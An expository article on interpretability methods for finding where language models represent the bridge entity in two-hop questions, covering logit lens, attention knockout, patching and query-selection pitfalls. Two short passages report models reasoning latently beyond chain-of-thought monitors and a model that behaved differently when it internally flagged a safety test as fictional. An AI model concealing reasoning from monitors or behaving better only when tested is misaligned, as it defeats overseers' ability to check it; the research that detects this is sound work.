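# Locating bridge entities in transformer layers with attention knockout and vocabulary projection

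## Two-hop questions and the parts of a transformer

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model may continue with "Yoko Ono". Neither the prompt nor the reply mentions John Lennon, who recorded the song and married Ono. Most people would think of him first, and then of his wife. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, try to determine whether a language model also identifies Lennon first, and at what point in its computation.

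Researchers call a prompt of this kind a two-hop query because answering it requires chaining two facts. The example comes from *Hopping Too Late*, for which Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such queries from the public database Wikidata. They write each fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and a second entity. The two facts here are (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). The bridge entity is Lennon, who ends the first triplet and begins the second.

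| Symbol | Name | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | source entity | Imagine |
| r1 | first relation | performer |
| e2 | bridge entity | John Lennon |
| r2 | second relation | spouse |
| e3 | answer entity | Yoko Ono |
| t1 | source position | the last token of "Imagine" |
| t2 | last position | "is" |

Biran and colleagues call e3 the target entity. In English, the prompt gives the relations in the reverse of the order needed to answer it, so "spouse" comes first although it belongs to the second hop.

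### From tokens to a prediction

The models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J, and a name often takes up several tokens. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give "gine" as the last token of "Imagine", so t1 is the position of "gine". The last token of a name matters most because only its position can use information from all the others.

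The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, Llama 2 13B has 40 and Llama 3 70B has 80. At every token position there is one running vector, to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the update is

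$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention sublayer and $m$ the output of its MLP sublayer. (This leaves out bias terms and the rescaling step known as layer normalisation.)

Attention carries information from one position to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the receiving position and a key vector $k_j$ for every position it might draw on, and turns their match into a weight:

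$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}\right).$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of dimensions per head, and softmax converts a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then sums the vectors at the positions $j$ using these weights, transforms the sum with its own matrices and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$.

The term $M_{ij}$ is the causal mask. It equals zero when $j$ is at or before $i$, and minus infinity when $j$ comes later, which forces the weight to zero. A position therefore receives nothing from the tokens that follow it. In the running example, "spouse" and "performer" come before the song title, so nothing at those positions can depend on it. The first position where the model could identify Lennon as the performer of Imagine is t1. Both relation words come before t1, so the vector there could in principle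 hold the bridge entity, the answer, or both. Since "is" directly follows the title, any information about the song that reaches t2 must come from the title's own tokens.

The MLP sublayer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\!\left(W_I^{\ell}(a_i^{\ell} + h_i^{\ell-1})\right),$$

with two matrices of learned weights and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. One influential reading treats these sublayers as a key-value memory, in which a pattern in the input triggers the addition of stored information. It would be a mistake, however, to assume that every fact comes out of an MLP. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied one-hop prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Early MLP sublayers did most of the work of filling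 the subject's vector with related information, but in about 70% of predictions it was attention in the upper layers that extracted the particular attribute.

After the final layer $L$, the model normalises the vector at t2 and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score (a logit) per vocabulary token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{t2}^{L})\right).$$

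The additive form of the residual update is what makes the interior of such a model open to inspection. Writing it out from the bottom of the stack gives

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^{k} + m_i^{k}\right).$$

The state after layer 12 is thus a partial sum of the final state and has the same dimensions, so a researcher can multiply it by $W_U$ as though the model ended there. Each update is also a separate term, so one can look up which tokens the attention output of layer 20 at t2 favours, or set that output to zero and run the rest of the model.

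Projecting an intermediate sum through $W_U$ may not give a readable result. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes and that later layers can delete what earlier ones added, so the sum may hold information in directions that $W_U$ does not pick up. Zeroing one update also changes the later terms in the sum, because every later layer receives a different input.

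Within a single pass, information also moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Attention in layer 13, for example, uses the vectors that layer 12 produced. Balesni and colleagues point out that this constrains two-hop queries. Suppose a model stores the performer of "Imagine" around layer 20 and the spouse of John Lennon around layer 10. By the time the model identifies Lennon, the layer that could have retrieved his spouse has already run. To chain the facts in one pass, the model needs the first fact stored in an earlier layer than the second, or another copy of the second stored in a layer after the first.

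### Readable, moved and used

"Where in the model is John Lennon?" is an ambiguous question, and the literature has separate tools for the separate things it might mean.

Locating a bridge entity can mean finding the layers and positions at which its name can be recovered from the model's internal vectors. The simplest tool for this is the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an intermediate residual stream and checks how high the bridge entity scores. An entity is decodable by a given method if that method recovers it. The method has to be named because methods disagree. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that inserts the vector into a second prompt and has the model generate a description of it, and found bridge entities in early layers where a direct projection did not rank them among its top tokens. A method's failure to recover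 an entity is therefore weak evidence that the entity is absent from the vector.

The question may instead be how information moves between positions. The prediction is made at t2, so information about the song has to get there, and only attention can carry it. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to study this. They set the mask entry between two positions to minus infinity over a few consecutive layers and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They contrast this with methods that show where information is located, and the two kinds of method can easily give different results. Lennon might be decodable at t1 from layer 8 to the last layer, while attention moves information from t1 to t2 only between layers 12 and 16. A drop in probability also does not show which information moved. It could have been Lennon, or it could have been the title of the song, with the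 performer still to be worked out at t2.

Finally, activation patching can test where the bridge entity affects the answer. It replaces a vector at a chosen layer and position with the corresponding vector from another run, for instance one with a song by somebody else, to see whether the answer changes to match. A narrower intervention swaps only one concept within the vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives an example with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the internal component for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

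The same study shows that information can be decodable from a model without being used for the task at hand. The experimenters gave a model short passages without naming the language, which was Spanish in one case, and set it several tasks. The name of the language was decodable about equally often in all the tasks. They then replaced the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The sample was only eight passages, but the difference between the tasks was sharp, and a researcher could not have found it from the readouts alone.

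### Why the location matters

Researchers study two-hop questions partly to learn whether models combine facts internally at all. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) contrast traversing stored knowledge with storing every compound fact redundantly. Balesni and colleagues are concerned with oversight. Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it writes out intermediate steps, but this is only reliable if the model needs to write the steps down. In their experiments, models trained on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language without writing "Python" first. But when both facts were invented and the models had learned them from separate documents, accuracy without written steps was at chance. Such tests can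 show that models sometimes chain facts internally, but not where in the model this happens.

Locating the bridge entity can help explain why a model sometimes answers both one-hop questions correctly but gets the two-hop query wrong. Biran and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity often emerges too late, in layers above those that hold the second fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a different problem in an eight-layer transformer they trained from scratch on artificial facts. They found strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5, but the upper layers failed to apply the second relation to it whenever the model had seen the second fact only as a standalone statement. These two failures leave different traces across the layers and would call for different remedies.

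How a model answers two-hop questions also affects editing, in which engineers alter its weights to change a single fact. Suppose they change the stored performer of Imagine. If the model chains the two facts, its answer about the performer's spouse should change too. If it has stored the compound fact separately, it will still answer "Yoko Ono", and as Yang and colleagues observe, editing the base facts will then never be enough. Even in a model that chains, an edit to Lennon's spouse that only takes effect at layer 8 will not affect a query in which Lennon first appears at layer 12.

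Bridge entities are also a convenient test case for methods that read a model's unspoken reasoning, because the experimenter knows in advance which word should appear. *Hopping Too Late* and its successors use questions about topics such as songs and spouses, but auditors would like to apply similar tools to more worrying material. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in a model's intermediate layers during a safety evaluation, and suppressing those representations could bring out hidden harmful behaviour. How far such readouts can be trusted depends on whether the methods work in cases where the right answer is known.

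### Two rival pictures

In the simplest account of a correct answer, the model takes the two hops in order, as a person would. The vector at t1 comes to encode John Lennon, attention passes this information to t2, and the model retrieves his spouse there. Biran and colleagues propose a pathway like this, with the first hop in the early layers, the transfer in the middle layers and the second hop in the later layers.

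In the other account, the model never recalls Lennon (e2). As Biran and colleagues note, it could treat "the spouse of the performer of" as one relation and go directly from the song to the answer. It could also simply have learned to associate Imagine with Yoko Ono from texts that mention both.

These accounts predict different results for interventions. If the model chains the two hops, replacing Lennon with another singer should make it output that singer's spouse. If it relies on a direct association, its answer should stay the same. The predictions for readouts differ much less, because a model with a strong link between the song and its performer may well represent Lennon at t1 whether or not any later layer uses that representation.

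A model can also do both. Yang and colleagues expect several pathways to contribute to the same prediction, from shallow co-occurrence of words to genuine multi-hop reasoning, and they caution that the chained pathway can exist without largely determining the output. The balance may also vary from query to query. The pathways may be hard to separate in the running example, since much of what people have written about Imagine also mentions Yoko Ono.

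## Choosing queries that require the bridge entity

A correct answer to a two-hop query is evidence of chaining only if the model had no easier way to reach it. Researchers must therefore choose queries carefully before looking inside the model, because a layer profile averaged over badly chosen ones can reflect something other than two-hop reasoning.

### The Wikidata queries and their filters

Biran and colleagues built their queries starting from the bridge entity. They took a fixed list of entity types and sampled the entities with the most statements in Wikidata to use as e2. They then collected facts leading into and out of each entity and joined each pair of facts into one phrase, using a hand-written template for every relation, which gave the 82,020 queries. Choosing entities with many statements favours famous bridges, which models are likely to know. But the same article will also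 mention a singer's songs and spouse together more often if the singer is famous.

To find queries that a model could answer without reasoning, they gave it two incomplete versions of each prompt. One version, "The spouse of the performer is", omits the source entity. A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably naming somebody popular. The other version, "The spouse of Imagine is", omits the first relation. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", that suggests a direct link between the song and Ono. They dropped a query for a given model if that model answered either version correctly under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This removed 10% to 14% of each model's queries and left 70,625 for Llama 2 7B.

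From the rest they drew two groups per model, one of queries that it answered correctly and one of queries that it got wrong.

| Model | Correct group | Incorrect group | Share of all queries removed by the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 388 | 351 | 13.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 554 | 413 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 379 | 371 | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 656 | 595 | 14.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 173 | 202 | 10.9% |
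| Pythia 12B | 172 | 372 | 9.7% |

They sampled up to 100 queries per type of bridge entity for the correct group and up to 50 for the incorrect group, to keep any one type from dominating. The totals suggest that this only partly worked. With at most 50 per type, the 595 incorrect queries for Llama 3 70B must cover at least 12 types. If the same 12 types were available for Llama 2 7B, at least nine of them had fewer than 100 queries in its correct group. An average over that group gives more weight to the types that the model answers correctly more often.

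### Checking that the model knows both facts

Biran and colleagues put a query in the correct group if the model correctly answered both the two-hop query and its first hop ("The performer of Imagine is"). They did not check the second hop for this group. They put a query in the incorrect group if the model answered both single hops correctly but got the two-hop query wrong.

Suppose a model completes the two-hop query with "Yoko Ono" but completes "The spouse of John Lennon is" with some other name. The query still enters the correct group, although the model has not shown that it can recall a fact that chaining would need. The wording of the single question may have caused the wrong completion, or the model may have reached Ono by a shortcut. The incorrect group excludes any query for which the model fails a single question like this.

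This problem least affects comparisons of where Lennon becomes decodable at t1, because both groups passed the first-hop check. Comparisons involving the answer entity are less reliable, because the correct group may include queries that the model answered without chaining the two facts, and the groups may also differ in how well the model recalls the second fact. Either difference could produce a gap between their layer profiles.

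The obvious fix is to require that the model know both facts for every query in both groups. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) applies this rule across 26 datasets, so that errors reflect a failure to combine facts rather than a missing fact. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also requires both facts. It tested three small models on 20 chains, and together they missed only one of 120 single-hop questions. On the first phrasing of the combined question, each model answered 11 or 12 of the 20 correctly. A second phrasing raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 12 to 14. Some queries will therefore change groups when reworded, even if the model knows both facts, so it is worth testing several phrasings before calling a query a failure.

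The wrong answers are also worth recording. These models often answered with the bridge entity itself, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A single "incorrect" label would not distinguish this failure from naming an unrelated city.

One of the 20 chains runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. A model can know both facts and still answer "Paris" just because the tower stands there. Testing each hop separately shows that a model knows the facts it needs for chaining, but it may have answered without chaining them.

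### Shortcuts that survive the filters

The damaged prompts of Biran and colleagues would catch the Eiffel Tower query if the model answered "Paris" without the first relation. They can miss a shortcut that depends on the whole prompt. Imagine a crude model that scores each possible answer by adding up associations with the words it sees:

$$s(e_3) = a(e_1) + b(r_1) + c(r_2).$$

Suppose "Imagine" adds 2 to Yoko Ono's score, "performer" adds 2 and "spouse" adds 1, while the best other answer always scores 4. Ono ranks first with the full prompt, scoring 5, but drops to 3 and falls behind if either "Imagine" or "performer" is removed. The query passes both filters, even though no term in the sum involves John Lennon. Real models are not additive in this way, but a model that has memorised a sentence about the wife of the man who sang "Imagine" could behave similarly.

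Greedy decoding makes such cases harder to spot because it shows only the top answer. Ono could rank a close second on both damaged prompts. Recording the probability or rank of that answer would give a more sensitive test.

Deleting words also produces odd sentences. Songs do not have spouses, so a model may treat "Imagine" in "The spouse of Imagine is" as a person's name. It may also interpret "Imagine" as referring to its singer, Lennon, and retrieve his wife, in which case the filter discards a query on which the model does chain. Replacing the song with another keeps the sentence natural, and Yang and colleagues used such substitutions in their 2024 study.

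Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on facts about invented people, giving each person a spouse and each spouse a city of birth. The model failed to combine the two facts when it learned them from separate documents, but it answered some two-hop questions correctly when both facts were in the same document. They count this as successfully combining facts, but they also suggest that the shared documents made e1 directly predictive of e3, which would be a shortcut in the sense used here. They say e1 can predict e3 this way only if e3 comes after e1 in the document, because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

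They have the same worry about real facts. They controlled for some shortcuts when they ran frontier models on Biran and colleagues' queries, but warned that the models could still have memorised the answers from their training text.

### Keeping the source and answer apart

A stricter design excludes queries whose source and answer may have appeared together in training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a query about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name will have appeared near "United States" many times in the training data, and "United States" is a good guess for a question about countries anyway.

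Their dataset, SOCRATES, leaves out queries where the two entities might have appeared in the same training sequences. They also chose relations and facts to limit guessing, and removed cases that a model could answer by guessing or by exploiting a partial match between names. They then measured latent composability, which is how reliably a model that knows the separate facts combines them without writing out the intermediate step.

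The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models reached 80% when the bridge was a country and 5% when it was a year. Yang and colleagues also found that models built an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on the kinds of query where they combined facts well.

The figure for countries is good evidence that models can chain facts without relying on co-occurrence. The gap between countries and years shows that averaging over a mixed set can mislead. If most of the correct queries have countries as bridges, their average layer profile may not represent queries with years or people as bridges. Researchers should plot each bridge type separately, or at least match the types between the groups they compare.

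The exclusion is only as reliable as the search behind it. Balesni and colleagues doubt that anyone can filter documents at the scale of a pretraining corpus reliably enough to settle how much models memorise. Experimenters who write their own training data can count how often a query's source and answer appear together. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) reports that this happens within a single one-hop training fact for 528 of its 6,133 held-out two-hop queries. A model relying on that link alone would therefore score at most 8.6%, and a much higher score needs another explanation.

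A third approach is to invent the source entity, so that no pretraining document could have paired it with the answer. Balesni and colleagues made 17 datasets that each link fictional people to real things, such as Kevin to his favourite programming language. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct recalled more than 99% of the invented first facts and about 65% of the real second facts, but it answered only roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps.

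Balesni and colleagues may slightly overstate their case when they conclude that shortcuts could not have produced above-chance accuracy here. One of their fictional people, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could guess Finland from the name without having learned the invented fact. Pairing names and countries at random would remove this clue.

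### Guessing from the relations

Sometimes a model can guess the answer from the relation words alone. If most queries about the currency of a singer's country have "euro" as the answer, a model can do well without identifying the singer or the country. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* limits this in a dataset of real-world facts. It groups queries by their pair of relations, allows no answer to account for more than 20% of the queries in a group, and discards any group with fewer than ten different answers. It also removes paths that end at the entity where they began.

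With artificial facts the control can be exact. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) uses 200 entities and ten relations, each of which pairs every entity with exactly one other and leaves none out (an entity may also be paired with itself). If $\pi_r$ is the pairing for relation $r$, the answer to a two-hop query is

$$e_3 = \pi_{r_2}\!\left(\pi_{r_1}(e_1)\right).$$

Applying one such pairing after another gives another one-to-one pairing, so each of the 200 entities is the answer for exactly one source entity. Someone who knows only the relations has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing correctly. Without this design, the last few relations in a long chain could almost determine the answer.

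Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, applies a similar standard to real facts. One of his questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The two facts are largely unrelated, so a text is unlikely to state them together. He aimed to keep the success rate from guessing the most common answer below 5%, and applied the same limit to the intermediate values. He also avoided phrases that work as a fixed name for the bridge. "The 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him, which turns a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

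On this set, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and GPT-4 answered 9.7%. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4, the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question; without this padding, they scored 46% and 17%. The padding would complicate a layer study because it adds hundreds of positions where the bridge entity could be present.

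### Word order and what each position can know

Because of the causal mask, word order limits what a readout at a given position can mean. In the running example, both relations come before the title, so the model has the whole question at t1.

"Imagine's performer's spouse is" is the same query with the title first, so the model processes the title before either relation. Lennon may still be decodable at the title because the model associates him with the song, but the model cannot yet be responding to a request for the performer. That request first appears at "performer", and the spouse relation first appears at "spouse".

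| Prompt | First position with the whole first hop | First position with both hops |
|---|---|---|
| "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" | "Imagine" | "Imagine" |
| "Imagine's performer's spouse is" | "performer" | "spouse" |
| The query about Johansson and the Olympics | "born" | "country" |

In the query about Johansson, her name comes before "was born" and the words about the Olympics come after it. The end of her name, t1, is too early to look for the year because the model has not yet read "was born". If 1984 is decodable at "born", the model has found the year before reading the words about the Olympics. This order helps separate the two hops, because an answer decodable before the second relation appears must come from an association or a guess.

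If a question names the person last, the positions before the name cannot contain information about the bridge entities. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses questions in this order, with chains of up to four relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". It therefore reports readings only for positions after the name.

Word order can also change when the computation appears to happen. Geva and colleagues split their one-hop prompts by whether the subject came at the start. Information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers either way. But when the relation came first, blocking attention to the relation words hurt the prediction more and across a wider range of layers. They suspect a positional bias in GPT-like models, where blocking attention to the first token usually hurts the prediction whatever that token is.

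*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that, with a one-hop template that named the subject first, the relation affected the last position at clearly earlier layers than the subject did. The gap narrowed with two templates that put the relation first. The safest approach is therefore to keep the order fixed within a query set or to plot each order separately. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) plots them separately, using GPT-4o to label each prompt as entity-first or relation-first.

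### Matching names

Every check so far relies on deciding whether the model gave the right name. A model may write "USA" where the database has "United States". An experimenter who accepts only the database's name will put this correct answer in the incorrect group. On a damaged prompt, the same mistake hides a shortcut, so the filter keeps a query it should remove. The experimenter should therefore use the same list of accepted aliases for the filters, the single-hop checks and the final answer.

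Some questions also have several right answers. Lennon was married to Cynthia Powell before he married Ono, and many other singers have recorded "Imagine". A model that answers "Cynthia" has arguably chained the facts correctly. Greenblatt avoids one version of this problem by using only Nobel Prize years with a single winner.

Names of several tokens cause trouble inside the model. At the output, one can score a whole name $w_1, \dots, w_n$ by feeding its tokens in one at a time:

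$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt. A direct projection of an intermediate vector gives just one list of scores over single tokens. Researchers therefore often look for the first token of the name. For John Lennon this is usually "John", which would fit John Coltrane equally well, so a high score for "John" is poor evidence that the model has identified Lennon. Adding aliases makes a match more likely but also raises the risk of a false one. Lennon took Ono as a middle name, and a search for every token of his full name would count a readout of his wife's surname as the bridge entity.

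Balesni and colleagues avoid multi-token names by choosing people and cities whose names are single tokens for Llama 3. Some of these names are also ordinary English words. In their example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing, so "Hay" or "Showing" in a readout may not refer to a person or a city. With real names, the practical approach is to keep only queries in which the bridge's first token differs from the first tokens of the source, the answer and the other bridges in the set, and does not appear elsewhere in the prompt.

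Finally, the queries should be balanced across individual names as well as types. If Lennon is the bridge in a third of the queries, a method that returns "Lennon" for every song will seem to work a third of the time.

### Checklist for a usable query

The right-hand column applies each check to the running example.

| Check | "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" |
|---|---|
| Each hop has one correct answer, with aliases listed in advance | Fails: Lennon married twice, and other singers have recorded the song |
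| The model answers both single hops correctly, whichever group the query is in | Depends on the model |
| The model fails without e1 and without r1, and e3 also ranks low in both cases | Depends on the model |
| e1 and e3 do not appear together in the training text | Fails |
| The commonest answer for this pair of relations is rare | Depends on the rest of the set |
| The words describing the bridge are not a fixed name for it | Passes |
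| The first token of e2 is distinctive and absent from the prompt | Fails: "John" is too common |
| The word order is known and matches the rest of the set | Both relations come before e1, so t1 has the whole question |

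## Reading the residual stream with the logit lens

With a set of queries in hand, an experimenter can start looking for John Lennon inside the model. The logit lens applies the formula for the model's final prediction to the residual stream at any position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{\ell})\right).$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

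For the running example, the experimenter runs the prompt once and saves the residual stream at every layer. The experimenter then applies the formula at t1, the usual position to read for the bridge entity. This gives one list of scores per layer, and the experimenter looks up the first token of "John Lennon" in each list. The method needs no training, so it is easy to repeat at other positions and on thousands of queries.

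When comparing results, it matters how a study numbers layers, where it reads the stream and how it handles normalisation. Yang and colleagues (2024) number layers from 0, so their layer 31 is the last layer of Llama 2 7B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count characters, takes one reading before each attention sublayer and another partway through the layer, before the MLP sublayer. Comparing the two can show which sublayer changed a score. The study normalises a saved vector only if it has not already been through a normalisation step.

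The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to a 48-layer version of GPT-2. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and by the middle of the network the output was often a good guess at the next word. After the words "model with 175", for instance, one of the intermediate guesses was "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma. The actual next word was "billion".

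These readings concerned the next word, but researchers soon used the same projection to study stored knowledge. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied it to the outputs of MLP sublayers (their "feed-forward layers") and credited the projection to a 2021 paper by Geva and others. In their 2023 study of one-hop facts, Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the last token of a subject's name. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". Searching for "Lennon" at the last token of "Imagine" uses the lens in the same way.

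### Rank, probability and the "first" layer

The lens returns tens of thousands of numbers per layer, which researchers reduce to one in several ways. They may record the bridge token's rank (1 is the highest), the logarithm of its probability, or only whether it is among the top $k$ tokens. Depending on the measure, they may reach different conclusions about where an entity first appears.

Suppose a vocabulary has just five tokens, and the lens gives the following invented logits at t1.

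| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| "the" | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| "Paul" | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "song" | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "band" | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank of "John" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Log-probability of "John" | −1.45 | −0.86 | −0.17 |

At layer 8, the probability of "John" is

$$\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0} + 4e^{0.8}} \approx 0.23.$$

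At layer 8, "John" ranks first, but its probability is only slightly higher than those of the other four tokens. A researcher who requires rank 1 will report layer 8 as the first layer that qualifies. One who requires a probability of at least 0.4 will report layer 16, even though "John" has dropped to second place there, and one who requires at least 0.5 will report layer 24. "John" meets a top-two criterion at all three layers.

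A token can reach a rank threshold many layers before it stays there. In the example, "John" first reaches rank 1 at layer 8 but holds it only from layer 24. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) recorded both the earliest and the final crossing of a rank threshold and found similar patterns, but they were tracking tokens that the model went on to output. A bridge entity never appears in the output, so it could rise at t1 and then fade, in which case the two measures could give very different layers.

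In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an even split would give each one a probability of 0.00002, so a token can rank first with a probability that looks tiny. A large $k$ can produce false hits. If the order were random, a given token would land in the top 50 once in 1,000 readings, and counting a hit at any of 32 layers would raise the chance to as much as about 3%. Real rankings are not random, and a common name such as "John" may reach the top 50 much more often than this, whatever the song. It is best to save the token's exact rank and log-probability at every layer, so that one can try several thresholds later.

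### Projecting a single update

The residual stream is a running total, so a high score for Lennon at layer 24 may be left over from something an earlier layer added. To find which sublayer added it, one can project a single attention or MLP output instead of the whole stream. The 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues justifies this by linearity. Leaving out normalisation, and writing $h$ for the stream before an MLP update $m$,

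$$W_U(h + m) = W_U h + W_U m.$$

The update therefore adds an amount to each token's score. In the invented example, everything added between layers 8 and 16 raises "John" by 2.0 and "the" by 2.4, and lowers the other three tokens by 0.8. The update's top token is "the", so a researcher who looked only at the top token would miss the large rise in "John".

Whole MLP updates can be hard to interpret. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for themes among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each projection. For GPT-2, the students could link 46% of the tokens from whole updates to a theme, but the theme was often common function words or punctuation. Without those, the figure fell to 11.8%. Splitting each update into the contributions of single columns of the MLP's second matrix raised the figure to 36.7%. One column gave high scores to "drinks", "coffee" and "tea".

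For two-hop queries, Biran and colleagues projected every attention and MLP update at t2 onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the first token the model then generated. The table gives the share of queries with a match at some layer, and the average layer of the first match.

| Model | Group | Attention: share | Attention: mean layer | MLP: share | MLP: mean layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
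| Llama 2 7B | Correct | 25.5% | 24.7 | 33.2% | 25.2 |
| | Incorrect | 14.8% | 23.4 | 28.4% | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Correct | 28.8% | 32.0 | 68.5% | 33.1 |
| | Incorrect | 14.2% | 27.0 | 51.5% | 31.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct | 9.7% | 26.7 | 17.6% | 27.8 |
| | Incorrect | 25.3% | 27.4 | 11.8% | 24.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Correct | 21.9% | 56.3 | 48.1% | 68.0 |
| | Incorrect | 21.8% | 65.7 | 36.1% | 67.0 |
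| Pythia 6.9B | Correct | 11.5% | 21.8 | 36.4% | 20.5 |
| | Incorrect | 28.2% | 23.4 | 33.6% | 21.2 |
| Pythia 12B | Correct | 27.9% | 22.2 | 38.9% | 22.4 |
| | Incorrect | 43.2% | 23.6 | 47.0% | 23.3 |

MLP updates promoted the predicted token more often than attention updates in 11 of the 12 groups. In the incorrect group for Llama 3 8B, attention updates promoted it more often (25.3% versus 11.8%). The predicted token in the incorrect groups belongs to a wrong answer, so those rows show how the model reaches its mistake.

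This differs from the one-hop prompts in GPT-2 and GPT-J, where attention usually extracted the answer. The second hop may work differently from a simple factual question, but the difference could also come from the models, since the two studies used different ones. Biran and colleagues suggest that the substantial shares for attention may indicate several pathways.

Many of the shares are also low. For Llama 3 8B's correct group, they add up to 27.3%, so for at least 72.7% of those queries no single update had the predicted token on top. The model may have built up the answer from many updates that each ranked another token first, as in the invented example. The test also considers only the top token, so it counts a tiny update the same as a large one.

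### The entity recall score

To look for the first hop, Yang and colleagues used the lens on whole residual streams. One of their prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for which the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They read the vector at the last token of the phrase that describes him, which is t1 when the song title ends the phrase. Their entity recall score at layer $\ell$ is the log-probability of the first token of his name:

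$$\mathrm{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2, x) = \log\, \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{t1}^{\ell})\right)_{w_1},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $w_1$ is the token, such as "Stevie".

A single score is hard to interpret because a log-probability of −9 for "Stevie" could be high or low, depending on how common the token is and how the lens behaves at that layer. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with an altered version that no longer described Stevie Wonder, and counted how often the original gave "Stevie" the higher score. If the description made no difference, this would happen about half the time.

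They altered the prompts in two ways. Entity substitution replaces the song, which gives "the singer of 'Thriller'". Relation substitution keeps the song but changes the person's relation to it, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

The second control is needed because a song title may raise the score of its performer's name whatever the question is. The "Iron Man" readings show how much a name can evoke by itself. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that, in the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at the end of a subject's name were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. If "Superstition" always raises the score of "Stevie", entity substitution will produce a difference even in a model that ignores the words "the singer of". Relation substitution keeps the title in both prompts, so the title's general association with Wonder cannot explain the difference.

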